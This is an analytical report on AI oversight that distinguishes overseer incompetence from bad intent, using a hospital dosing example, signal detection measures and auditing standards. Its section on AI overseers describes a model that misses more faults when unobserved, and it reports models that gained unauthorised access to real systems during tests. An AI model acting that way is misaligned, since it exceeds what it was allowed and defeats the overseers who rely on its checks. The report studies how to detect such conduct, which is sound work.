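# Distrust of Competence and Distrust of Intent in the Design of AI Oversight

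## What an overseer is, and two reasons to distrust one

An overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system checks what the system does and has the power to stop or correct it. A radiologist who signs off on a machine's reading of a scan is an overseer, and so is a government agency that can order a product off the market. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a hospital, where the staff who watch a medical AI have to catch its errors, its discriminatory outcomes and any other output that endangers a patient's health, safety or rights.

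An overseer can fail for two different reasons. They may lack the skill, facts or time to tell a good output from a bad one, or they may recognise a bad output and choose to let it through. Training can help an overseer who doesn't recognise faults, but it won't make a corrupt one honest and may teach them which faults nobody else will notice. A background check may uncover a bribe, but it won't detect incompetence. Anyone who designs oversight therefore has to decide how to divide a limited budget between guarding against each failure.

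### Three parties and a bad dose

The simplest case involves an AI system, an overseer and a principal. The overseer is the person, body or AI model that has the task of checking the system and can stop or correct it. The principal is the person or public on whose behalf the overseer acts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. The problem of distrust also arises with the committees, companies and governments that check AI systems, and with the AI models that developers now use to check other AI models.

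Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that recommends drug doses, and a reviewer must approve each recommendation before a nurse acts on it. The system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a man whose failing kidneys cannot clear the drug. The reviewer approves it, and he bleeds. In one version, she could not see the fault because her screen did not show the kidney results and she did not know the drug well enough to look for them. In the other, she saw the fault but approved the dose because the system's supplier pays her a bonus for every month in which she overrides few recommendations. The patient, the dose and the entry in the hospital's log are the same in both versions.

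An overseer's ends are right or wrong only relative to a principal, so a designer has to settle who the principal is before asking whether the overseer is loyal. The reviewer works for the hospital, but the check exists for the sake of the patients. If managers tell her to clear the queue by five o'clock, whatever it takes, she can do exactly what her employer wants and still fail the patients. This report treats the patients as the principal in the hospital example.

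### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that a person must meet to serve that purpose.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that may require a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. A stop button that does not work gives an overseer only a "pseudo-option", and so does an organisation that routinely ignores the overseer's objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. The overseer's knowledge can have gaps, as long as it is sufficient for the job. Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any of the available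 actions and carry it out. People lose it when they are drunk or badly short of sleep, and can also lose it through boredom, such as when they monitor a fleet of self-driving cars and nothing ever happens. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others.

On this account an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so effectiveness can be summarized as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This summary fits the two reviewers rather well. The one who took the bonus had everything she needed to stop the dose, and she is to blame for the bleed. The one with the incomplete screen may have been very conscientious,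 but the man still bled.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions because they see it as something that makes the conditions more likely to hold. A competent person will more easily get and keep epistemic access and self-control, and will use her powers in the right way. But a single term is useful for sorting failures, so here competence means the skill, knowledge, attention and time an overseer needs to judge correctly. It includes epistemic access and the part of self-control that involves staying focused on the work. Because it also includes time, competence depends partly on the job, and even a superb physician is not competent to review recommendations if she gets only eight seconds for each.

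Intent is the ends an overseer pursues in the role, whether or not they match the principal's. "Motive" means the same thing.

An overseer's power to change outcomes is separate from both her competence and her intent. A reviewer whose override button doesn't work may be competent and honest, and the fault lies with whoever designed her role. Whether she has this power is the first thing to check, because her judgment and intentions hardly matter if she could not have changed the outcome.

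A lack of self-control is not clearly a failure of either competence or intent. In *Politics*, Aristotle named loyalty, administrative capacity and virtue as the qualifications for high office, then asked why someone able and loyal would also need virtue. He answered that people who know and love their own interests do not always attend to them, and may neglect the public's interests in the same way. Such an official has the skill and the right ends but still does not act. The careless reviewer, discussed below, raises the same difficulty.

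An overseer can also lose competence without any change in intent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the AI now does the work that used to provide that practice. A reviewer who has not calculated a dose by hand in three years may be a worse overseer than she was on her first day, even though she cares about her patients just as much.

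### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Research on trust reached a similar distinction by a different route. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust within organisations, reviewed earlier lists of the qualities that make someone trustworthy, one of them ten items long, and kept three. Ability is the set of skills that give a person influence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which a person wants to do good to the one who trusts him, aside from selfish profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the one who trusts him finds acceptable.

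Mayer and colleagues hold that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and illustrate this with a mentor at work. A mentor may have great ability and known integrity but no particular attachment to his junior colleague. If she confides her mistakes to him, he may use the information to help the company at her expense. A devoted mentor who doesn't understand office politics may tell the wrong person and damage her career while trying to help her.

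Ability corresponds to competence, and intent covers both benevolence and integrity. A reviewer could have integrity without benevolence if she felt nothing for her patients but applied the dosing rules scrupulously, and most patients would accept that. Integrity also depends on whether the person relying on someone accepts the principles he follows. Somebody who unwaveringly pursues profit at all costs has integrity in this sense only if the person relying on him accepts that principle. Consistency alone therefore doesn't earn trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict his reaction, but that doesn't make them more willing to bring him bad news.

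People can rate these qualities separately when asked to in a questionnaire. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) had 77 participants take part in a simulated session with an academic adviser, who in most conditions had an AI assistant, and rate the adviser's expertise, benevolence and integrity. An adviser who made a mistake and then asked the AI to check the schedule scored significantly lower on expertise than one who got it right alone. Among advisers who made no mistake, how they used AI did not significantly affect perceived benevolence or integrity. The study is small and measures impressions, so it is evidence about how people assign distrust, but it doesn't establish whether they distrust the right person.

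The distinction is much older than this research. In *The Federalist 57* (1788), James Madison wanted a constitution to find rulers with the "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue" the common good, and then to take precautions to keep them virtuous, but he proposed none to keep them wise. According to *Intellectual Aptitude and the General Interest in Bentham's Democratic Thought* (Schofield, 2022), Jeremy Bentham separated intellectual aptitude, the knowledge and judgement to promote the general interest, from moral aptitude, the motivation to do so. He added active aptitude for doing it.

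### Error and fraud

Company law makes a similar distinction between directors' duties of care and loyalty. Auditors have had to turn the distinction into working procedure. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), classifies a misstatement in a company's accounts as fraud or error according to whether the action behind it was intentional. *AS 2401*, the equivalent standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States, makes the same distinction. Both standards concern the people an auditor checks, but the distinction also applies fairly easily to an overseer, whose approvals can be wrong by accident or on purpose.

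The IAASB warns auditors that they run a higher risk of missing fraud than of missing error, and that procedures that detect error may not detect fraud, because fraud can be concealed. Anyone who checks the file can find a mistaken invoice, but a forged one may come with forged supporting documents, and if several people collude, the auditor can find false evidence persuasive. In the hospital, a colleague who glances at the full chart will catch the dose that the uninformed reviewer let through, but the reviewer on a bonus can mislead that colleague by typing a plausible clinical reason into the notes.

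Size matters less with fraud. The IAASB ordinarily treats even a trivial fraud by senior management as material, partly because it raises doubts about the integrity of the people who run the company's controls. Something similar should hold for overseers. After an honest miss, the hospital needs to review other patients with bad kidneys who received the same drug, whereas after discovering the bonus, it needs to review everything she approved from that supplier.

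Often, though, an auditor cannot tell whether a misstatement is due to error or fraud, because an optimistic manager and a dishonest one can report the same figure. The IAASB acknowledges this difficulty for accounting estimates and other areas that rest on judgement. In a separate text on professional scepticism, the IAASB (2025) also recognises that managers' bias may be intentional or unintentional, and counts it as fraudulent when they mean to mislead.

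According to the IAASB, fraud involves an incentive or pressure, a perceived opportunity and some rationalisation, and otherwise honest people can commit it if the pressure is sufficient. This is a good reason to distinguish incentive from intent. An incentive is a reward or penalty that gives an overseer a reason to act one way, whatever the overseer's character. The supplier's bonus would be an incentive even if the reviewer ignored it, and the hospital can ban it without judging her character.

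Incentives can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the party it should be checking. Money is the obvious cause, but a reviewer may also be captured without a bonus, and without noticing, if she learned the system on the supplier's course, phones the supplier whenever she is in doubt and hopes to work there one day.

### Two tests

Nobody can inspect an intention directly, so a definition based on intentions is of little use to a hospital or a regulator. Two hypothetical questions are closer to something they could investigate. The first, the remedy test, is whether more skill, information or time would remove the failure. The second, the gain test, is whether the failure would remain if the overseer had nothing to gain by it.

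The uninformed reviewer's failure is one of competence, and money has nothing to do with it. She would reject the dose if her screen showed the kidney results and explained what they mean for this drug. The reviewer on a bonus shows a failure of intent, driven by an incentive. She already has the results, so a better screen would change nothing, but ending the bonus would change a great deal.

Most real overseers are less tidy than these two. In the table, "gain" includes the avoidance of a loss.

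| Overseer | Would skill, information or time remove the failure? | Would it remain with nothing to gain? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired reviewer | Yes | Yes | Competence |
| Auditor who wants repeat business | No | No | Intent, through an incentive |
| Sincere ideologue | No | Yes | Intent, with no incentive |
| Coerced official | No | No | Intent, through a threat |
| Careless reviewer | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on the cause |

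A tired reviewer at a hospital misses a fault in the eleventh hour of her shift that she would have caught in the second. This is mostly a failure of competence, since rest would fix it and she gains nothing by the miss. But Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as an obstacle to fitting intentions as well as to epistemic access and self-control, which seems right, because past a certain point tired people stop caring. Of the sixteen influences on oversight that they chart, seven bear on both epistemic access and fitting intentions, so the two kinds of failure are distinct but share many causes. Each overseer in a chain also needs a separate diagnosis. If the hospital knows the danger of such long shifts and will not pay for a second reviewer, the reviewer's failure is one of competence and the manager's is one of intent.

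Suppose the supplier hires an auditor to assess the dosing system, and he hopes to be hired again next year. He has what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict, the only one of their sixteen influences that acts on intentions alone. Their own example is a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and police the fairness of the hiring software. The auditor may look at a doubtful error rate, think of a reason why it is acceptable, and believe that reason. Under auditing standards, this would be unintentional bias rather than fraud. It still counts as a problem of intent under the two tests, because more data would only give him more to explain away, whereas a rule against reappointment would remove the incentive. Even for readers who reserve the word "intent" for conscious purposes, the useful response is still to change who hires him or for how long.

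A purely financial view of bad motives misses the sincere ideologue. A reviewer might believe that nobody over eighty should receive expensive treatment, and therefore approve every recommendation to withhold it. She is skilled, rested and well informed, and nobody is paying her to do this. Sterz and colleagues give a harsher example, a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Both overseers act on principle, so a ban on gifts would not stop them. They still lack integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because the people they act for do not accept those principles.

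The remedy test requires some care with the ideologue, however. If the reviewer opposes the treatment because she thinks it does not work in old patients, and good trials would change her mind, then she has a false belief and the failure is one of competence. If she accepts the trials and withholds the treatment anyway, the failure is one of intent. In practice, people tend to hold the factual belief and the moral one together, and give up neither easily.

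A coerced official knows that the system is unsafe and certifies it because a minister has threatened her job, or someone has threatened her family. More training would not help, and the failure ends when the threat does. It is therefore a failure of intent, but only in the narrow sense that her goal in the role, keeping her family safe, is not the public's. It would be cruel to call her corrupt. She arguably lacks self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it, since they require an overseer to be free in her actions in a relevant sense, and on that reading she is not fully responsible. The danger to the public is the same as with a bribe, because someone else controls the approval. The remedy is different because a search for officials of better character would have selected her in the first place, and her replacement would face the same minister.

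The remaining case is the careless reviewer, who has the skill, the chart and the time, but approves the dose without looking. Often this happens because the system has been right for months and checking it begins to seem pointless. Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness" for this, and say it could be a problem of self-control or of intentions that no longer fit the job. The tests can't settle which it is in general, but they indicate that we should look at how the reviewer responds to a report on the faults she has missed. If the report is enough to make her careful again, she lacked information about her own performance. If she reads it and still approves doses without looking, she values an easy afternoon above her patients, and that ease is a gain to her just as a bonus would be, though a smaller one.

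A reviewer who leaves the lab results unopened because she suspects what they contain has a worse fault than ordinary carelessness, though a related one. Either kind of remedy would work here. She would reject the dose if she had to see the results, because she would not knowingly harm the man, and she would open the file herself if the bonus were taken away.

### Intent without a mind

The overseers discussed so far have been people, with feelings about their patients and their families. A committee or a company has no single mind, but observers can still sensibly say that an industry has captured its regulator. For an AI overseer, we can define intent by how its errors change, without settling whether it wants anything. The errors show intent in this sense if they change so as to serve some end when the opportunities change.

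Suppose the hospital replaces its reviewer with an AI model that checks the dosing system's output, and the model passes 4 percent of the bad doses. If the misses are mostly on rare drugs, and the rate stays the same whoever made the recommendation and whether or not a pharmacist will recheck the case, the model is not good enough at the task. Suppose instead that it misses 1 percent when a pharmacist will recheck and 9 percent when nobody will, and that the additional misses all favour one supplier. Lack of skill explains this poorly, since the model had the skill on the cases that the pharmacist rechecked. The rise in misses when nobody will recheck is stronger evidence of intent than a steady lean towards one supplier would be, because a model might lean that way just by favouring recommendations whose wording resembles its training data, whatever the consequences.

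The two tests are mostly thought experiments when applied to a person, because nobody can send the reviewer back to that afternoon with a better screen. Researchers can do almost exactly this with an AI model by rerunning it from a chosen moment with some of the evidence altered. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so for a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, it had attributed the conduct largely to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. In September, it judged the conduct misaligned and attributed it to biased reasoning and recklessness, although it found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped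 it.

That case is hard for the remedy test because information did eventually work. But it took far more information than an impartial reader would have needed, and that excess distinguishes this conduct from an honest mistake. The hospital reviewer who won't believe the chart until she sees the patient bleeding has the same problem.

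## What an overseer's errors reveal about skill and motive

With signal detection theory, a hospital can separately measure how well a reviewer tells bad doses from good ones and how much evidence she needs before she objects to a dose. Psychologists first used the theory for physical signals such as a tone. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, arguing that oversight cannot be effective unless overseers reliably detect errors. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

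One of these two measurements roughly tracks skill and the other roughly tracks motive, so both are useful to the hospital. But the hospital can't reliably diagnose a reviewer from her log, because a corrupt reviewer's record can look like ordinary, middling work.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The hospital starts with a batch of doses it already knows to be sound or faulty. The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty doses the reviewer blocks. The false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of sound doses she blocks. She could get a hit rate of 100 percent by blocking everything, so H means little without FA.

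The theory then assumes that she judges how suspicious each dose looks on a single scale. Her impressions of sound doses form a bell curve, and her impressions of faulty doses form another of the same width but with a higher average. The curves overlap, so some sound doses look worse to her than some faulty ones. She therefore sets a cutoff and blocks any dose above it.

Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she tells faulty work from sound work. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) defines it as the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and she is guessing. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a fault she requires before objecting, measured as the position of her cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. She requires strong evidence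 if c is positive and objects on weak evidence if it is negative.

Nobody can see the curves, but the hospital can work out both quantities from H and FA. It needs a function, z, that turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its average, so z(50%) = 0. About 69 percent lies below a point half a standard deviation above the average, so z(69%) = 0.5, and by symmetry z(31%) = −0.5. If the reviewer's cutoff is k standard deviations above the average for sound doses, then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cutoff and leaves the sensitivity:

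d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Averaging them and reversing the sign gives k − d′/2, which is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Researchers have begun to measure the criterion of AI overseers in the same way.

### A better reviewer who catches less

Overseer A catches 69 percent of faulty doses and wrongly blocks 31 percent of sound ones. Her d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and her c is 0. Overseer B catches 50 percent of faulty doses and wrongly blocks 2.3 percent of sound ones. Since z(50%) = 0 and z(2.3%) = −2, his d′ is 2 and his c is 1. B is much better at telling good doses from bad, yet he lets through more bad ones because he won't object until he is nearly certain. If he moved his cutoff to c = 0, he would catch 84 percent of faulty doses and wrongly block 16 percent of sound ones, with no gain in skill.

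Whether he should move it depends on how common faults are and on what each mistake costs. Douer and Meyer give the formula for the best cutoff, in terms of a quantity called β. This is the number of times likelier an impression right at the cutoff is to come from a faulty dose than from a sound one. If p is the share of doses that are faulty, the best value is

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a wrong block / cost of a missed fault]

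With bell curves of equal width, the best c is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′.

Suppose one dose in ten is faulty, delaying a sound dose does one unit of harm, and passing a faulty dose does twenty. Then β* = 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, and a reviewer should block a dose even when her impression of it is about twice as likely to come from a sound dose as from a faulty one. The best criterion is about −0.4 for B and −0.8 for A. The table shows what different remedies would achieve over 1,000 doses.

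| Reviewer | Faults missed, of 100 | Sound doses blocked, of 900 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A now (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 31 | 278 | 900 |
| A with the best criterion for her skill | 10 | 556 | 750 |
| A after training (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 16 | 143 | 460 |
| B now (d′ = 2, c = 1) | 50 | 20 | 1,020 |
| B after training (d′ = 3, c = 1) | 31 | 6 | 620 |
| B with the best criterion for his skill | 8 | 247 | 410 |

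Telling A to be more suspicious helps a little, but she would then block most of the sound doses along with the faulty ones. Training helps her far more. For B, new instructions help more than even a very large amount of training, and they are presumably cheaper. The table also shows why a hospital shouldn't rank its reviewers by skill alone. With the harms assumed here, A does better than B, and she would whenever a missed fault was more than about thirteen times as bad as a delay.

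### Reasons for a strict criterion

B's reluctance could easily look like a bad motive. When one dose in ten is faulty, his cutoff is right for someone who thinks a missed fault is only 1.2 times as bad as a delay, and a patient's family would want to know why he considers a bleed so minor.

But his values may not be the cause. Perhaps ward staff phone to complain every time he blocks a dose, and nobody traces a missed fault back to him. He is then responding to an incentive, which the hospital created and can change. Or he may agree with the hospital that a missed fault is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but believe that only about one dose in 150 is faulty. The formula then gives exactly his cutoff. He is wrong about how often the system fails, and the hospital can correct him by showing him the figures. A strict criterion can therefore come from his values, from pressure or from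 ignorance, and H and FA are the same in each case.

A strict criterion is sometimes correct. If wrong blocks were as bad as missed faults, the best c for B would be 1.1, slightly stricter than his current one. Honest people also vary in strictness. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that examiners who mark written answers differ in severity, and that one examiner's severity can drift over time.

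Screen design can also shift a criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of sixteen words, including misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked without help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation prepared with GPT-4 and set up to be right 70 percent of the time. The recommendation came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Everyone did ten trials with feedback and ten without.

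The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but they did in criterion (c). A hit in this task means finding a theme rather than a fault, so a lower c means accepting a match on less evidence. From a cautious baseline of 1.16, c was lower by 0.19 for people who saw only the recommendation, by 0.34 for those who also saw an explanation, and by 0.21 for those who also had the exploration tools. The group that had aid but no recommendation was 0.09 below the unaided group, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about such puzzles were more sensitive but had the same criterion as others.

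The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, with only twenty trials each, and Benk and Miller call for larger samples and tests on expert populations. It also isn't clear how far a shift towards accepting matches carries over to a reviewer whose job is to object, although automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, would push her in a similar direction. The experiment does establish that a criterion can shift without any change in what people want, since nobody was bribing the participants to find themes. A hospital that notices such a shift in a reviewer should therefore check what her screen shows her before it investigates her finances.

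Sensitivity, too, depends on more than skill. A careless reviewer will have a low d′ however much she knows, and she may be careless because she has stopped caring. Her d′ also depends on who decides what counts as a fault. Langer and colleagues note that anyone who measures the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. The ideologue described earlier, who opposes expensive treatment for anyone over eighty, will approve decisions to withhold it and object to decisions to provide it. Her d′ may be close to zero, or even negative, when measured against the hospital's standard, even though she applies her own standard very precisely.

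### A favoured vendor

A reviewer who is dishonest only some of the time is a harder problem. Overseer C is as skilled as B, with d′ = 2, and has a sensible criterion of 0. But she approves everything from one vendor, which supplies a fifth of the doses. Assume that this vendor's doses are faulty as often as other vendors'.

| C's doses | Faults caught | Sound doses blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
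| Other vendors | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 |
| Favoured vendor | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| All together | 67.3% | 12.7% | about 1.6 | about 0.35 |

The pooled figures are four-fifths of the figures for the other vendors. They look like those of a fairly able reviewer who is slightly reluctant to object. A manager who saw only these figures might send her on a refresher course, which would teach her to catch faults she already sees.

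She may not even get the course. At the costs used above, C's pooled record costs the hospital about 770 units per 1,000 doses, against 900 for A and 1,020 for B, so the only disloyal reviewer has the best overall result. This is a reason to worry about rewarding overseers for their overall results, because the 770 figure depends on the favoured vendor's doses being no worse than average. Once that vendor realises that nobody checks its work, it has less reason to check the work itself. If its fault rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, the number of faults C approves would triple, and her skill with the other vendors would not reduce it.

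No single approval would expose her. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people's judgments about discrimination, gives the example of a civil servant who is unfriendly to an immigrant. To tell whether this is discrimination or just bad manners, an onlooker has to compare it with how the civil servant treats everyone else. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from longer-term oversight, which uses data from days or weeks of cases. They are writing about monitoring AI systems, but the hospital also needs to monitor its reviewers over the longer term so that it can compare their decisions across cases.

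A breakdown by vendor makes C's behaviour obvious. She objects to about 23 percent of doses from the other vendors and to none from the favoured one. The hospital can notice this without knowing which doses were faulty. Twenty doses from the favoured vendor would be enough to make it suspicious, since a reviewer who treated all vendors alike would let twenty in a row through less than 1 percent of the time.

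It should still compare similar prescriptions, because the favoured vendor might specialise in simple ones that deserve fewer objections. Test designers face the same problem when they check whether an exam question is unfair to one group of candidates. Peh and colleagues describe a standard solution, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which matches candidates from the two groups by total score, compares their success on the question within each score band, and then pools the comparisons. A hospital could similarly match doses by drug and by how ill the patient is, then compare C's objections to the favoured vendor with her objections to other vendors within each matched set.

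Breaking errors down by category has two weaknesses. Somebody must think of the right category, and C's loyalty might be to a particular doctor or drug rather than to a vendor. Testing many categories also produces false leads. If the hospital tests forty and flags any result that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it should expect about two false leads even from a blameless reviewer.

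The other weakness is that even a large gap does not prove favouritism. Since z(0) is minus infinity, d′ = z(H) − z(FA) is undefined when H and FA are both zero. C's record with the favoured vendor is therefore no evidence about whether she could have recognised its faults. She may have missed them because this vendor's screen hides the kidney results and everything on it looks fine to her.

The hospital can settle this with planted test items. It takes a faulty dose of a kind that C reliably blocks, changes the patient's details, and puts it in her queue twice, some weeks apart, once under another vendor's name and once under the favoured vendor's. Everything else about the dose, including how the screen displays it, stays the same. A pharmacist stands by to stop it reaching a ward. If C blocks the dose under one name and passes it under the other, lack of skill can't explain the difference,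 because both decisions required the same skill. An honest reviewer with C's ability would pass three independent faults in a row only about once in 250 tries, so a few pairs are enough to catch someone who approves everything.

Subtler favouritism is harder to detect. If C merely raised her criterion to 1 for the favoured vendor, she would still catch half of its faults, and the hospital would need roughly thirty planted faults under each name to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The hospital must also keep the planted faults secret. Peh and colleagues warn that a test question which circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. A leak inflates a corrupt reviewer's results more than a weak one's, because a weak reviewer who recognises a test dose may still get it wrong, while a corrupt one will get it right and go on favouring the vendor everywhere else.

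### How people read a single failure

Most principals form their view of an overseer from one scandal, because they don't have a thousand doses to analyse. In 1979, Reeder and Brewer offered an influential account of how people make such judgements. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) used it to explain how accused people regain trust.

On this account, people assume that someone with high ability can perform well or badly, but that someone with low ability cannot perform well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of competence and one failure as only weak evidence of incompetence, because able people have bad days. When judging honesty, they assume that a dishonest person can behave honestly when it pays or when someone is watching, but that an honest person will never behave dishonestly. They therefore give little weight to one honest act and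 a great deal to one dishonest act. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single theft makes someone an embezzler even if years pass without another.

They tested a consequence of this with 200 business and management students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter raised an allegation that the applicant had filed a return understating a client's capital gains in her last job. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and others heard her accused of doing it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

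An apology generally worked better when the applicant was accused of acting out of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of acting intentionally. The difference appeared in the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her. According to Fuoli et al., later experiments have consistently found the same pattern. In a second study, Kim and colleagues added evidence about whether the applicant was guilty. When the evidence went against her, a denial did more damage than an apology.

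The tax return was the same in every version, as the dose was for the two hospital reviewers, but students' trust depended on the alleged reason and on what the accused said about it. This is rather discouraging for oversight, because a corrupt reviewer who understands it will deny everything, or confess to ignorance and apologise. Her explanation is therefore weak evidence of whether she was incompetent or dishonest.

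We can check whether the habit itself is reasonable with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 reviewers secretly favour a certain vendor and pass all its faults. The other 950 are honest, have C's skill, and miss 15.9 percent of faults. If a reviewer passes one faulty dose from that vendor, all 50 corrupt reviewers would have done the same, but so would 151 of the honest ones. The probability that she is corrupt is therefore 50 out of 201, or 25 percent, up from 5 percent, so she is still probably honest. The probability rises to 68 percent after a second such miss and 93 percent after a third.

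Those last two figures assume that an honest reviewer's misses are independent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the vendor's screen hides the crucial result from everybody, an honest reviewer might well miss all three faults for that reason, and the probability of corruption after three misses falls from 93 to 34 percent. A hospital that counts misses without checking for a common cause will therefore accuse honest reviewers.

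A plainly dishonest act is different. Suppose one in five corrupt reviewers would falsify a patient's notes, but only one in a thousand honest reviewers would. A single falsified note then makes it 91 percent likely that its author is corrupt, so people are right to take it very seriously. But the result depends almost entirely on how rarely honest people do such things. The auditing standards described earlier hold that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. If pressure at this hospital is so bad that 2 percent of honest reviewers would falsify a note, the probability drops to 34 percent, and the hospital should be at least as worried about the pressure as about the reviewer. Later work has also qualified the account of how people judge honesty. As its title suggests, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* concerns people of moderate rather than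 perfect virtue, whom others expect to lapse sometimes.

The habit is half right about competence. Suppose that half the reviewers have A's skill and half have C's, all with a criterion of 0 and no favourites. One missed fault raises the probability that a reviewer belongs to the weaker half from 50 to 66 percent, a modest change. But one caught fault raises the probability that she belongs to the stronger half only to 55 percent. Routine successes are even less informative than failures because weak reviewers catch most faults too. One success is strong evidence of ability when a weak reviewer would rarely achieve it. If strong reviewers catch an obscure drug interaction half the time and weak ones catch it one time in fifty, a single catch makes it 96 percent likely that the reviewer is strong. A hospital that wants to learn about skill from a few cases should therefore use hard ones.

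### Overseers who know that someone is judging them

The analysis so far has assumed that counting the reviewer's errors doesn't affect how she works. If she knows that the hospital counts them, she may behave differently, and the change will depend on whether she thinks the hospital doubts her skill or her motives.

Fox and Shotts (2009), in *Delegates or trustees?*, analysed this problem for elected politicians, who differ in both competence and policy preferences. A delegate does what the voters want, and a trustee does what he judges best for them. Fox and Shotts show that voters who care most about competence encourage politicians to act as trustees, while voters who care most about shared preferences encourage them to act as delegates. Voters are most likely to select for competence when they have little doubt about what politicians want. Politicians therefore choose policies partly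 for what the choice will suggest about them. A politician who knows more than the voters may still choose the popular policy, because rejecting it would suggest that his aims differ from theirs.

The model is about elections, but a reviewer has similar incentives. If the hospital suspects her of favouring a vendor, she can block a few of that vendor's sound doses to prove her independence. A breakdown by vendor would then show extra false alarms for that vendor, and she would look either incompetent or hostile to it. If the hospital trusts her loyalty but doubts her skill, she gains by overruling the system on some obscure point that displays her knowledge, even where she would privately have allowed the dose. In both cases the hospital's suspicion has distorted the evidence it meant to use.

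The strength of this effect depends on how carefully the people in charge interpret what they see. In *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*, Woon (2012) ran a laboratory experiment on whether voters try to pick better politicians for the future or to punish bad results. Rational-choice theory predicts that forward-looking voters who are unsure of a politician's character will focus on picking, so the threat of punishment is not credible. The results contradicted the theory's predictions. A hospital manager may likewise just punish bad outcomes. The reviewer would then gain less from displaying good character and more from avoiding decisions that could be traced to her.

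Secret test doses reduce the problem but don't remove it. A reviewer who knows which decisions the hospital will examine can easily make a show of independence in those decisions. If any dose might be a test, and the hospital already knows which test doses are sound, it will count a sound test dose she blocks to look independent against her as an ordinary false alarm.

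## Which failure is repaired by training, information, vetting and rotation

Once a hospital has some idea why a reviewer fails, it can train her, show her more information, send her fewer cases, look into her background, forbid gifts from suppliers, move her to another post or publish her decisions. Most of these measures address only a lack of competence or only bad intent, and a few repair one while making the other worse.

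### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act deals almost entirely with competence. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. *Article 26* covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the hospital. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

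Neither article covers what an overseer wants, who pays her or where she hopes to work next. A hospital could appoint the reviewer who receives the supplier's bonus and still comply with the wording of both, if she had the training and the authority. Even the extra rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must confirm a match, requires only that both have competence, training and authority. Bribery law and professional codes would cover some of what the Act leaves out. A regulator might also read "support" as including protection from pressure, but the wording does not require that reading.

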